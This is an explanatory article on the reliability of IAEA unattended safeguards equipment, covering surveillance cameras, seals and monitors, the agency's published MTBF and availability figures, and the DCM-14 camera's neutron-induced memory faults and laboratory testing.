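# Reliability, outages and false alarms of IAEA unattended safeguards equipment

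## What the equipment does and what counts as a failure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The measures it uses are called safeguards, and the main treaty behind them is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under Article III, every party without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all source and special fissionable material (broadly uranium, thorium and plutonium) in its peaceful nuclear activities, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). On 30 June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, according to the agency's yearly report to its member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

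The basic method is accountancy. A state reports how much material it holds and where, and inspectors take their own measurements to check the report. The IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels of checking. Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies and test them with radiation instruments to check whether a whole item is missing. They weigh items and count neutrons, with an accuracy of a few per cent, to check whether part of an item is missing. They send samples to a laboratory that can measure to better than 1% to detect whether a state is removing small amounts over a long time.

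An inspector's measurement holds only for the day it is made. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on verification and had 1,367 facilities and other locations to cover, an average of between ten and eleven days each. Some operations last longer than an inspector can reasonably stay (refuelling a light water reactor can take weeks), and some areas that fuel passes through are too radioactive to enter. So the IAEA leaves seals and instruments behind. It calls seals and physical barriers containment, and cameras and other monitors surveillance. A broken seal indicates that someone may have opened the container. Together, containment and surveillance preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that material has not moved or changed since inspectors verified it.

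The IAEA's handbook gives a second reason, that inspectors can measure the same material less often as long as continuity of knowledge holds. When the equipment fails, they may have to measure some of that material again.

Equipment is "unattended" if it records for long periods with no inspector present. If it also sends its data off the site, the IAEA calls this remote monitoring. For both, the handbook requires high reliability and proof that the data come from the device they are attributed to, neither of which it requires of ordinary hand-held instruments.

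### Cameras, monitors and seals

Surveillance cameras are installed in storage areas, in and near the ponds where spent fuel cools, and at transit points where material can pass. The IAEA article *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* (about 2016) describes the current type, the next generation surveillance system. It has a housing that reveals tampering, batteries that can run it for extended periods without outside power, and three layers of cryptographic protection for its data. A separate core component shields the optical sensor and cryptographic keys and has its own tamper detector.

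Cameras record movement but cannot measure radiation, so the IAEA also installs radiation monitors. It uses both to track used fuel from CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design. Operators replace fuel bundles several times a day, and neutron and gamma detectors count the bundles as they move from the core to the pond. A typical CANDU power reactor has around 20 sensors. After about five years in the pond, the fuel goes into a cask for the journey to a store. A neutron detector on the cask records the radiation level, which would change if someone altered the contents on the way. The detector can run on batteries for up to eight weeks. At the store, a gamma monitor records the loading of the silo while a camera photographs it. The radiation record shows only that the level rose, so inspectors need the photographs to see why.

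Process monitors measure a plant's operating conditions. In a research reactor, the IAEA records the temperature and flow of the cooling water and uses them to calculate the reactor's power, since a reactor that runs above its declared power may be producing plutonium. In a centrifuge plant, the online enrichment monitor combines a gamma detector, which measures the uranium-235 in a pipe, with pressure and temperature sensors, which give the total quantity of uranium gas. The enrichment level is the share of that uranium that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The calculation needs all of these readings, so a fault in one pressure sensor is enough to lose the result.

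Seals are either passive or electronic. The oldest passive seal is a numbered metal cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces. Inspectors remove it, bring it back to Vienna and compare the markings with the agency's record. It has no electronics to break down, but it gives no information until inspectors retrieve it. An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre at short intervals. If the pulse does not come back, the seal logs the time, date and duration of the opening in encrypted memory. Plant operators may open and close these seals themselves, and inspectors later compare the log with the operator's declared activities. A newer device uses lasers to detect anyone entering a storage area, which removes the need for a seal on each cask. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed it at five facilities in four states.

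### One image, from the lens to the conclusion

A camera above a spent fuel pond takes still pictures, because stills use less battery power than film and are easier to review. The IAEA fixes the interval in advance, at anything from one second to ten minutes or more. A camera produces 144 pictures a day if it takes one every ten minutes, and 86,400 if it takes one every second. Intervals are short at enrichment plants and long at storage sites. Gabor Hadfi, who headed the surveillance team, explained in the IAEA article that if moving material takes a crane, even infrequent pictures will show suspicious activity.

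A gap in the record matters if it is longer than the shortest time in which someone could move the material and put everything back. If removing a cask from a store takes six hours, a camera that fails for twenty minutes cannot have missed a whole removal, but one that fails for a weekend could have. The number of lost pictures is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

After the camera cryptographically protects a picture, the picture travels over a secure link to Vienna or a regional office if the facility has remote data transmission. Otherwise, it stays on site until an inspector reviews or collects it. The IAEA lists early detection of deteriorating equipment among the benefits of remote transmission. Without a link, a camera that fails the day after an inspection may stay out of service until the next one.

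Software then picks out the pictures in which something moved. By mid-2025 the IAEA had also authorised deep-learning software for this review at seven facilities in Canada. An inspector makes the final judgement by checking whether the selected pictures fit the plant's normal running and the operations the operator reported, often using the radiation data as well.

In most cases the evidence is consistent, and the material keeps its verified status. If the lights were off, machinery blocked the view, or several hours are missing, the result is inconclusive, which means that the record is too incomplete or unclear to show whether anything happened. An inconclusive result does not imply wrongdoing. An anomaly is more serious. The IAEA formally declares one when an unusual condition limits its ability to conclude that nobody diverted material. If other evidence cannot fill the gap, continuity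 of knowledge is lost and inspectors must re-verify the material by counting, identifying or measuring it again, under rules that depend on the type of material and how hard it is to reach. An inspector with a hand-held detector can quickly re-verify fresh fuel on a rack, but spent fuel in a closed silo may be impossible to measure directly.

The IAEA uses dual containment and surveillance to avoid re-verification where it would be hardest. Two independent devices that share no way of failing cover the same material, so if one fails, the other still keeps a record. Two cameras of the same model on one power cable would not qualify, because a single power cut or design fault could stop both (a common-cause failure). A camera and a seal come much closer to qualifying, since the seal does not need light and the camera does not touch the container's lid. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA approved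 a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. Inspectors also commonly fit a metal cap seal and a fibre-optic seal to the same item to improve reliability. This protects against a weakness in either design, although an accident that crushed the lid could still destroy both.

### How much equipment there is

At the end of June 2025, the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 active items in its asset registry, which had cost it more than €259 million. These items support work at headquarters and in 59 states. This is the widest count but the least useful for judging failures, because it covers more than the instruments at nuclear plants. The agency's yearly summaries cover a narrower range of equipment.

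| Year | Cameras maintained | Seals verified | Measuring systems used | Facilities with remote data transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,425 | 25,900 | 1,064 | 140 |
| 2021 | 1,378 | 27,900 | 1,072 | 148 |
| 2022 | 1,414 | 25,600 | 1,240 | 159 |
| 2023 | 1,376 | 26,000 | 1,056 | 165 |

The IAEA had 1,133 cameras in 2009 and 1,425 in 2019, and the number has barely changed since. The seal figures count the seals that inspectors verified during the year, such as the 27,900 reported for 2021, and combine metal caps with electronic seals, so they do not show how many electronic seals are running at a given time. The figures for measuring systems also mix different kinds of equipment. The 1,240 systems reported for 2022 include everything that measures nuclear material without destroying it, from portable units to large fixed installations.

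For unattended radiation and process monitors alone, the IAEA's article from about 2016 gives around 160 systems with 700 detectors and sensors in more than 40 countries. Elsewhere it gives the number of "radiation and other sensors" as 400, so the official total depends on what is counted.

Only the figures in the last column have risen every time. Even so, 165 facilities are about one in eight of the 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards in 2023. Many of the rest hold little material and may need no instruments. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists expanding remote transmission as a priority for the safeguards department, and also describes a growing workload and strained budgets. The agency also seeks support for future cameras that are less sensitive to climate.

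### Four kinds of loss

A data stream that stops or becomes abnormal looks much the same from IAEA headquarters in Vienna whatever the cause, but different causes do different damage and need different remedies.

When a camera's sensor fails or its battery runs out, it records nothing usable, and no later repair will recover the missing hours. This kind of loss is the most direct threat to continuity of knowledge, and a second device is the main protection against it.

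A device can keep working after its data link fails. A camera, for example, stores its pictures until the link returns or an inspector collects them. The record is then complete, but the IAEA would learn late of anything that happened in the meantime. If the storage fills up first, or someone destroys the stored data, the record has a gap. "Outage" can refer to either the delay or the gap, so any figure for outages should come with a note on which it counts.

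In a false alarm, the equipment delivers complete data, but the data indicate tampering or undeclared activity that did not take place. For example, an electronic seal might log an opening because of a fault in its fibre. Inspectors then have to find out what happened, and they cannot treat the seal as intact until they do.

Finally, the host state can switch equipment off or have it removed, as Iran did in June 2022 with cameras the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal.

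Telling these causes apart remotely depends largely on state-of-health data, the reports that a device sends about its own power, storage, temperature and tamper sensors. If the battery voltage fell for a week before a camera went silent, the likely cause is a flat battery. If every device in a building stopped in the same minute, the likely cause is a power cut. Neither pattern is proof, because a state that wanted to move material unseen would want the camera to appear to have broken down by itself. Even when inspectors are sure that the fault was innocent, they may have to re-verify the material because the cause of the fault doesn't show what happened while the camera was off.

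### What evidence exists

Public evidence about failures comes in several forms, all incomplete. The IAEA publishes totals, such as an availability percentage for all its field systems, and engineers have published figures for mean time between failures (the total operating time of a set of systems divided by the number of failures). Laboratories have reported when components failed under radiation, heat and humidity, but they test one stress at a time, while equipment in a nuclear plant faces several at once. Replacement programmes and maintenance papers show which parts wore out, but seldom how often inspectors lost a record as a result. A few large outages have public histories because the sites were already in the news. A smaller failure, such as a two-day camera outage at a quiet storage site, would rarely become public.

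The detailed records are mostly confidential. Each year the IAEA gives its Board of Governors a Safeguards Implementation Report, which is the basis for the much shorter public Safeguards Statement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The Board also receives reports on single countries. One on Iran, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), is marked "For official use only", although a copy is now online. When the agency and Iran agreed on practical arrangements for inspections in September 2025, the head of the IAEA (2025) said that the text, as a safeguards implementing document, was "not a public one". Outsiders therefore learn some of the most important facts through leaks. The Associated Press saw one confidential report on Iran and reported in the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement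 its monitoring responsibilities* that the IAEA could not give the current size, composition or whereabouts of the country's enriched uranium.

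## Published reliability figures and what they leave out

The IAEA has quantified the reliability of its surveillance equipment since the 1980s, but it has changed the measure over that time. None of the figures in this table comes with a count of failures.

| Period | Equipment | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Twin film cameras | Reliability, period not given | 95.7% |
| 2014 | Camera systems, unattended monitors, electronic seals | MTBF | Over 150 months |
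| 2018 and 2019 | The same, plus instruments that measure nuclear material | Availability | Over 99% |
| Years to mid-2020, 2021 and 2022 | As in 2018 | Availability | Over 99% |
| Year to June 2024 | As in 2018 | Availability | 99.9% |
| Year to June 2025 | As in 2018 | Availability | Over 99.9% |

### Film cameras in the 1980s

In *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, Hooper and Kerr (1984), both of the IAEA, compared measuring a camera's life by its running time before failure and by the number of frames it takes before failure. They found the number of frames more useful, probably because a film camera wears mainly when the shutter opens and the film advances, so a camera that takes pictures more often wears out sooner. For example, if a model failed after 50,000 frames on average, it would last about 347 days at one frame every ten minutes and about 174 days at one every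 five minutes. An average lifetime in months that combined cameras at both settings would not accurately predict how long a camera lasts at either one.

The film system the agency relied on most was the Twin Minolta, a pair of Super 8 cameras. Its reliability in 1986 was 95.7%, including human failures, according to *Transition to CCTV Surveillance for Safeguards*, a 1987 conference paper by Heaysman, Gaertner and other IAEA staff. They considered the system highly reliable. Their ten years of experience with television systems had been worse. The recorders were the weakest part, so two of the three television systems they described as replacements had duplicate recorders.

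The later figures leave out human failures. Staff using a film camera had to position and install it, then process and review the film, and a mistake at any step could lose the record. In 1986 Los Alamos National Laboratory produced *Quality assurance procedures for the IAEA Department of Safeguards Twin Minolta Camera*, which covered positioning, installation and film review.

The 95.7% figure also has no stated time period. A 95.7% chance of running without failure would be poor over a week but excellent over five years.

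### The 150-month target

In the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), the agency told its Board of Governors that its digital camera systems, unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals had all exceeded a target of 150 months between failures, but did not give the actual averages.

The IAEA restricted that report to official use, but the blog Arms Control Law hosts a copy, along with copies of later reports in the series. The copies appear to be genuine, since the totals for cameras, seals and measuring systems in the blog's copy of the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) match the agency's public summary for that year. However, the public reports from 2020 onwards use a different measure, so the 150-month figure comes only from the blog's copy.

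Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total operating time of all the systems divided by the number of failures. If 150 new systems run for one month and one of them fails, the MTBF is 150 months, but this does not mean that a camera lasts twelve and a half years.

Turning this average into a probability takes an assumption, which Hooper and Kerr also made for their film cameras: the failure rate is constant. A working system is then as likely to fail next month as in any other month, whatever its age. The chance that it survives for a time t without failing is

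exp(−t / MTBF)

where exp is the exponential function. With an MTBF of 150 months, a system has a chance of about 0.67% of failing in any one month. Its chance of surviving three months is exp(−3/150), or 98%. Over a year it is exp(−12/150), or 92%. Over the full 150 months it is only 37%, so most systems would fail at least once before they reached the average.

At the end of 2014 the IAEA had 1,354 cameras connected to 785 systems. At the target rate of one failure every 150 months, 785 systems would have about 63 failures a year. The systems beat that target, so 63 is a maximum. It is probably a little high for 2014, because the year began with only 612 systems, and an average of about 700 would give 56 failures. The 153 unattended monitoring systems would add at most 12 failures a year. The 207 electronic seals that the agency read remotely would add at most 17, but the IAEA gives no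 total for all the electronic seals in use.

The camera systems were installed at 263 facilities, about three per facility. If failures were spread evenly, roughly one facility in five would have had a camera system fail during the year.

The unattended monitors fail so rarely that their measured MTBF can vary widely by chance. If their true MTBF were exactly 150 months, they could easily have nine failures in one year and sixteen in another, giving MTBFs of 204 and 115 months. The IAEA does not say how many years its averages cover. If they cover only one, beating the target is decent evidence that the cameras' true MTBF meets it, but weak evidence that the monitors' does.

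The constant failure rate is also a simplification. Electronics often fail either early in life, from manufacturing or installation faults, or late, from wear. The 2014 fleet had equipment at both stages. It contained 987 older cameras and 367 next-generation ones, most of the latter installed within the previous year (IAEA, 2019). A single average failure rate may therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

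### Why 95.7% and 150 months do not compare

Rearranging the same formula gives the MTBF from a reliability percentage. The MTBF is the length of the period divided by −ln(R), where R is the reliability over that period and ln is the natural logarithm. For a reliability of 95.7%, −ln(R) is about 0.044.

If the 1986 figure covered three months, the MTBF was 3/0.044, or about 68 months. At that rate, the 785 camera systems of 2014 would have had about 138 failures a year, more than twice as many as at the target MTBF of 150 months. If the figure covered one month, the MTBF was 23 months. If it covered a year, the MTBF was 273 months, and the film cameras were more reliable than the 2014 target required. The MTBF equals the target if the period was about six and a half months.

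Three months is a reasonable guess for the period the Minolta figure covers. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008) calls a device reliable if it works without failure for the intended inspection period, and gives an inspector's three-month absence as an example. But that definition came two decades after the Minolta figure, and Heaysman and colleagues may have counted something else, such as the share of installations that produced a usable film.

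Human errors complicate the comparison further because they do not build up with time the way the formula assumes. Someone who loads the film wrongly loses the record on the first day, whether the next visit is one month or six months away. Even if the three-month guess is right, the cameras' own figure must be better than 68 months, since people caused some of the failures.

### What a system-level figure hides

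The IAEA attributed the 2014 result to redundancy, which keeps a system working when a single component fails. The 150-month figure therefore applies to whole systems, and individual parts could be much less reliable.

Suppose two cameras watch the same area and either is enough. They fail independently, and inspectors repair any fault on a visit every three months. The pair meets the target if the chance of both failing between visits is below 2%. Each camera can then have a 14% chance of failing between visits, because 0.14 × 0.14 is about 0.02, which means an MTBF of only about 20 months per camera. A hundred such pairs would have around 113 camera failures a year and eight system failures, in which both cameras in a pair fail. The official figure would count only the system failures, although technicians would have to deal with all 113 camera failures.

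The MTBF each camera needs depends heavily on how soon a failed camera is repaired. If inspectors came once a year instead of every three months, each camera would need an MTBF of about 37 months for the pair to meet the same target, because a failed camera would leave its partner working alone for longer. Hooper and Kerr discussed in 1984 how the time taken to repair one camera affects system reliability.

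Not every system can have worked this way, because with 1,354 cameras among 785 systems, at least 216 must have had only one. Any redundancy in those systems was in other parts, such as the power supply or storage, but the IAEA does not say which parts it duplicated. Even where a system had two cameras, they may have covered different areas.

A system can also record nothing useful without any component failing, for example when a crane blocks the camera's view or someone turns off the lights. Some early digital cameras changed the dates and times on their pictures, which damaged the record without interrupting it. The IAEA did not define a system failure in the 2014 report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it counted cases like these or lost data links. At the end of 2014, 285 systems were sending data remotely, and any of them could have lost its connection while its cameras continued to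 store pictures on site.

The MTBF also doesn't depend on how long failures last. It would be 150 months whether technicians had repaired all 63 camera failures within a day or nobody had noticed them until the next three-monthly visit. In the first case, the IAEA would have lost 63 days of recording out of about 286,500 system-days in the year, or 0.02%. In the second, each failure would have lasted about 45 days on average, and the loss would have been about 2,800 days, or 1%.

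Averages also hide differences between sites. Suppose that 39 of the 785 systems were in hot or highly radioactive rooms and each failed once a year, while the other 746 had 24 failures a year between them. The overall MTBF would still be about 150 months, but it would be 12 months for the systems in the harsh rooms and about 31 years for the rest. The average would badly mislead an inspector responsible for a plant with harsh conditions.

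Finally, the formula assumes that systems fail independently. A power cut that stops ten systems breaks that assumption, and might be recorded in the statistics as one failure or as ten.

### The change to availability

By its report for 2018, the IAEA was using a different target. It reported that its surveillance systems, measuring instruments, unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals had exceeded 99% availability, which it attributed to redundancy and preventive maintenance.

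The IAEA defines availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, rather than the usual share of time that a system is working. This suits a portable detector, which an inspector takes to a plant, uses and brings back. It is much less clear for a camera that runs day and night, because one use could be a day, a month or the whole period between two inspections, and the IAEA does not specify which.

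The choice makes an enormous difference. The agency had 908 camera systems at the end of 2018. If the target applied to them alone, it would allow these numbers of failures:

| Length of one use | Failures a year at 99% | Failures a year at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3,314 | 331 |
| One month | 109 | 11 |
| Three months | 36 | 4 |
| One year | 9 | 1 |

The old 150-month target would have allowed about 73 failures a year in the same fleet. The 99% target was stricter than the old one only if a use lasts longer than a month and a half, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

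It is also unclear whether each type of equipment passed separately or the IAEA pooled the results. If it pooled them, many successful measurements with portable instruments could offset a poor year for the cameras.

The IAEA again reported availability of more than 99% in August 2020. In 2021 it reported that COVID-19 travel restrictions had significantly affected both repairs and preventive maintenance, and in 2022 it again reported disruption to scheduled maintenance. Availability stayed above 99% in both years.

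Redundant equipment may have made up for the extra failures. Maintenance may also have fallen less than the restrictions suggest. Technical staff spent 1,208 days in the field in the year to June 2021, compared with 1,133 in 2019, though 209 of the 1,208 days went on safeguards activities such as inspections. Or the measure may be too coarse to show a moderate increase in failures. All three explanations fit the published figures.

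In 2024 the IAEA reported that the equipment had met its availability target of 99.9%. The following year it reported availability above 99.9%, using the same definition as in the report for 2018. The equipment may have performed just as well when the reported figure was "over 99%", since an availability of 99.95% also fits that description. The newer figures therefore do not necessarily show a tenfold fall in failures. The agency also wrote in 2024 that it had regularly achieved 99.9% in recent years, which makes a sudden improvement less likely.

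If a use lasts three months, the 99.9% figure implies a mean time between failures of about 250 years, which is hard to believe for electronics in humid stores and beside fuel ponds. More probably, a use is much shorter, or the IAEA counts a failure only when the backup has also failed.

### The missing counts

An outsider checking the 2014 claim would need the total operating time and number of failures for each type of equipment, along with the IAEA's definition of a failure. Checking the later claims would require the number of uses and the length of one use. A breakdown by site would show whether the failures cluster in a few difficult places.

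None of this would show how much the failures mattered for safeguards. That requires knowing the length of each gap in the record, the share of inspection periods that ended with an inconclusive result, and the number of gaps that inspectors could fill from a second device. The public reports give none of these figures, and the implementation reports have come to include less about whether inspections met their goals, according to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Washington think tank FDD.

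The IAEA probably holds much of the missing information. In 2014 it finished introducing a tool to track issues with its unattended monitoring systems, and in 2020 it was developing software to manage incidents and problems with safeguards equipment in general. The closest it came to publishing a result was its summary of internal quality reviews of about 230 verification activities in 2014. Reviewers found no significant concerns in more than 90% of them, but the IAEA did not say how many of the remaining cases, if any, involved failed equipment.

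## Laboratory tests of radiation, heat and humidity damage

The IAEA's reliability percentages do not show why equipment fails. The fullest public account of a failure's cause concerns the DCM-14, a digital module that the agency began installing in its surveillance cameras in 1998. Engineers took about two years to find out why it kept corrupting data. Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues describe the search in *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*. Some of them worked for Wyle Laboratories, which later tested the camera for a fee, so they had a reason to argue for more testing.

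### The search for the DCM-14 fault

In the early 1990s the IAEA decided to replace its analogue cameras because spare parts and manufacturers' support were becoming hard to obtain. Germany's support programme for the IAEA developed a digital replacement, the DCM-14. Tests began in 1996 and found several faults, which the developers corrected. In 1997 a camera on trial changed and corrupted its data, and investigators suspected bad grounding between the camera and its server. This was the only failure in field trials equivalent to one camera running for 170 months. The IAEA approved the digital systems in July 1998.

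Over the following year, cameras in the field occasionally failed, losing their internal settings and changing the dates and times on their pictures. The designer suspected an oscillator circuit, a reasonable guess because oscillators drive clocks, and released new firmware in December 1999. Between March and June 2000, cameras with the new firmware failed in the same way.

The IAEA's investigators then exposed cameras to magnetic pulses and ran extreme electrical and communication tests, but could not reproduce the fault. In August 2000 they asked the designer and the manufacturer for help. That month the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, irradiated a DCM-14 camera with neutrons, and the camera showed every symptom of the fault. Later tests at the IAEA's Seibersdorf laboratories supported the diagnosis.

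The cameras had single event upsets. A memory chip stores each bit, a one or a zero, as an electrical state. A neutron has no charge and usually passes through the chip without effect, but occasionally it hits an atomic nucleus and releases charged particles. These particles knock electrons loose, and if a memory cell collects enough of the charge, its bit flips. The chip is unharmed and works normally once the software writes the correct value again, so a technician who examines the camera on a workbench finds nothing wrong.

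The symptom depends on which bit flips. If a camera keeps time as a count of seconds, a flip in the bit worth 2^25 seconds moves the date by about 388 days. A flip in the stored settings changes a setting, and a flip in the running program can crash the camera. Ordinary electronics have the same problem on a smaller scale. Neutrons at ground level corrupt data and cause reboots in network servers, according to *Prediction, Detection and Classification Techniques of Faults, Errors and Failures*.

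The IAEA left radiation out of its original specification, so the developer did not design the cameras for it. The agency's standard qualification tests covered only operation, heat and humidity, mechanical stress, and electromagnetic interference. In 2000, the IAEA installed cameras in places with high neutron dose rates. Pepper and colleagues blame the incomplete specification, weak testing before installation, and the failure to check the specification before putting cameras in new environments. An installer who had checked it would have found no radiation limit, which should have been a warning.

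### What 170 unit-months could show

One failure in 170 unit-months gives an estimated MTBF of 170 months, slightly better than the 150-month target the IAEA reported on in 2014. But a single failure is very weak evidence. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of seeing one failure or none is

e^(−m) × (1 + m), where m = 170 / MTBF

The 95% interval for the true MTBF runs from about 31 to about 6,700 months. At 31 months, the trial would have had about 5.5 failures on average, and the chance of one or none would have been roughly 2.5%. At 6,700 months, the chance of any failure would also have been about 2.5%. For a fleet of 200 cameras, the interval corresponds to a range from 77 failures a year to one every three years.

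A trial with one failure would have needed about 710 unit-months, or 60 cameras running for a year, to show with 95% confidence that the MTBF was at least 150 months. Quanterion, a consultancy hired by Wyle, concluded that formal reliability demonstrations were very costly or difficult to carry out. Installed cameras provided evidence much faster than any trial. By about 2001 the IAEA had more than 200 digital units in the field, and 200 cameras accumulate 170 unit-months in 26 days.

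A longer trial might still have missed the fault. Upsets depend on how many neutrons reach the camera, so cameras in places with few neutrons could have run for thousands of months without an upset. Pepper and colleagues do not give the radiation levels at the trial sites. The 1997 failure had symptoms similar to those of the later failures and may have been an early upset that investigators wrongly attributed to grounding.

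### The Wyle tests

The US Support Program, through which the United States assists IAEA safeguards, then paid Wyle Laboratories in Huntsville, Alabama, to find the camera's limits. In tests that ended in 2001, Wyle examined two server-based systems and six camera units, each with a DCM-14 module, a camera and a battery in the IAEA's standard housing. In most tests, engineers raised the stress in steps until the system failed or the stress reached a set maximum.

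The IAEA told Wyle to expect peak temperatures of 50 to 55°C and humidity of up to 95%. Inside reactor containments, the sealed buildings around reactors, the gamma dose rate was 0.154 grays an hour and the neutron dose rate was 30 millisieverts an hour. A gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in a material, and a sievert adjusts that measure for harm to people. At that neutron dose rate, a person would receive 20 millisieverts, the usual yearly limit for radiation workers, in 40 minutes.

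| Stress | Expected at the sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity | Up to 95% | Worked in 100% condensing humidity |
| Temperature | Up to 55°C | No data lost from −40°C to 55°C |
| Power interruptions | Not specified | Withstood one second |
| Lightning surges | Not specified | Worked after surges of 2,000 volts |
| Fast electrical pulses | Not specified | Worked at 750 volts, stopped at 900 volts |
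| Static discharge | Not specified | Withstood 8,000 volts by contact |
| Gamma radiation | 0.154 grays an hour | Worked at 50 grays an hour, then suffered permanent errors at higher rates |
| Fast neutrons | 30 millisieverts an hour | Upsets at 3.3 million neutrons per cm², stopped at 33 million |

The cameras withstood damp, heat, cold and short power cuts, as well as drops and impacts that simulated handling and transport. Apart from radiation, only fast electrical pulses exposed a weakness. The cameras failed below 1,000 volts, the level at which Wyle had planned to start that test. Pepper and colleagues still list electromagnetic compatibility among the stresses that posed no significant risk.

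The gamma result seems reassuring about dose rate, because 50 grays an hour is about 325 times the rate inside containment, but it does not show how long a camera would last there. Gamma damage to electronics also builds up with the total dose. At the containment rate of 0.154 grays an hour, a camera would receive about 1,350 grays a year. Wyle's planned maximum of 16,000 grays equals almost twelve years of that exposure, but at 50 grays an hour it takes only 13 days. Electronics can respond differently to the same dose over 13 days and over twelve years, partly because some damage heals with time. Pepper and colleagues wrote that further tests of lower dose rates and of accumulated dose were planned or in progress.

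The neutron figures are fluxes, so the missing time unit is presumably a second. By a rough conversion, 30 millisieverts an hour of fast neutrons is about 20,000 neutrons per cm² per second, about 1/165 of the flux at which Wyle recorded upsets. Each neutron has a small chance of flipping a bit, so a weaker field makes upsets proportionally less frequent but does not eliminate them. An hour in Wyle's test field was equivalent to about a week inside containment. If a camera had one upset an hour in the test, it would have about one a week in the plant, often enough to ruin a three-month record.

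### What the laboratory could not reproduce

Wyle learned the site conditions by telephone and had no written document describing them. If the IAEA had given too low a neutron dose rate for some sites, the comparison with the test results would have been off by the same factor. The US Support Program later gave the IAEA access to instruments to measure the environment before installation, which addresses the problem more directly than more laboratory tests would.

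Eight systems are enough to find a design fault that all cameras share, but too few to estimate how often cameras fail. If one camera in ten had a bad solder joint, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six camera units had one.

Ageing is also hard to reproduce in a short test. Engineers usually speed it up with heat, because many of the chemical processes that wear out electronics run faster when hot. If those processes have an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, a month at 65°C ages a component about as much as ten months at 35°C. The IAEA generally wants equipment to last up to ten years, so simulating a full life at 65°C would take almost a year. Heating also does little to speed up wear from other causes, such as repeated plugging and unplugging of connectors.

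Most of Wyle's tests applied one stress at a time, though the humidity test also raised the temperature. They could not show, for example, whether a power dip that is harmless to a normally working camera would stop one whose memory already contains flipped bits.

### Remedies and costs

Pepper and colleagues listed four ways to make the DCM-14 cope with radiation and considered none of them ideal:

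- move the electronics outside the containment
- shield the camera
- harden the circuits against radiation
- redesign the hardware and software to withstand frequent upsets

Moving the electronics would leave a cable between the lens and the module that authenticates the pictures, where someone could tamper with the signal. The IAEA already had a version of the camera with a separate head, but the cable needs its own protection. Neutron shielding is bulky, which is awkward for a camera on a wall or ceiling bracket. Hardened parts are expensive, and the safeguards market is too small to spread the cost.

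Later equipment used the fourth approach. According to *Containment and Surveillance*, the IAEA required a new electronic seal to tolerate radiation through software. One technique was a watchdog, a timer that restarts the device if the program stops responding. Another was majority voting, in which the device keeps several copies of an important value and uses the one that most copies agree on. With three copies, if each has a one in 1,000 chance of an upset between checks, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. Voting works only if the device corrects the bad copy before another upset hits, and if one particle cannot flip bits in two copies at once. For a new radiation monitor, the designers also chose memory chips that neutrons do not easily upset, a sensible choice since smaller circuits are generally more sensitive to neutrons.

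Modifying cameras already in use can introduce new faults. It also leaves the IAEA with cameras of the same model that differ inside, so staff could put an unmodified camera in a neutron field by mistake. Pepper and colleagues therefore recommended a design review after every change and a record of each unit's configuration.

The US Support Program spent more than $500,000 on finding and correcting the fault, on top of its funding for independent tests. The IAEA was spending about $2.5 million a year on digital surveillance equipment from 1999 to 2001, and Wyle's tests cost less than 10% of the overall expense. If that expense means the three years of purchases, the tests cost up to $750,000, possibly more than finding and correcting the fault. On these figures alone, the financial case for the full test programme is weak. Pepper and colleagues base their case on harms they could not quantify,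 such as delays and lost safeguards coverage. There is also a case for cheaper testing, because one neutron exposure at the Fraunhofer Institute reproduced the fault, and the IAEA could have ordered it before approving the camera.

### Radiation tests since then

By 2008, radiation testing was part of the IAEA's qualification procedure. The agency used test criteria dated January 2002 and worked with the Atominstitut, a research institute in Vienna, on irradiation. The radiation test procedure was still being revised, according to *Containment and Surveillance*.

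By 2014 the agency was replacing the DCM-14 with the next generation surveillance system. The purchase involved independent third-party assessments, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014). No radiation results for the new camera appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare its radiation tolerance with the DCM-14's. Its designers knew about the earlier fault and probably allowed for it, but how much margin they left for use inside a reactor containment is unknown.

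### Drift in radiation and process monitors

An upset often leaves an obvious error, such as a picture with an impossible date. Radiation and process monitors can also drift, which is harder to notice because the reading changes slowly while the quantity being measured does not. Each reading looks plausible, so people notice drift only if they have something to compare the readings with.

Temperature is a common cause. In the online enrichment monitor described earlier, the gamma count is proportional to both the enrichment level and the density of the gas, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. At low pressure, density is proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature, so

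enrichment = k × C × T / P

where C is the gamma count rate, T the absolute temperature, P the pressure and k a constant from calibration. A pressure sensor that reads 2% high makes uranium enriched to 5% appear to be 4.9%. Near room temperature, a thermometer error of 3°C shifts the result by 1%.

The gamma detector can also drift with temperature. It identifies uranium-235 by the energy of its gamma rays, mainly 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), which it measures from the size of an electrical pulse. If the detector's amplification (gain) changes with temperature, the pulses change size and some fall outside the range that the software counts. *A Large-Volume GAGG(Ce) Detector Module for In-Beam γ-Ray Spectroscopy* (2026) gives figures for a modern light sensor in a physics instrument, not in safeguards equipment. The sensor's gain changes by about 1.7% per °C at a fixed voltage, or nearly 7%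 over 4°C. With automatic compensation, the measured energy shifted by at most about 0.9% during a 4°C change.

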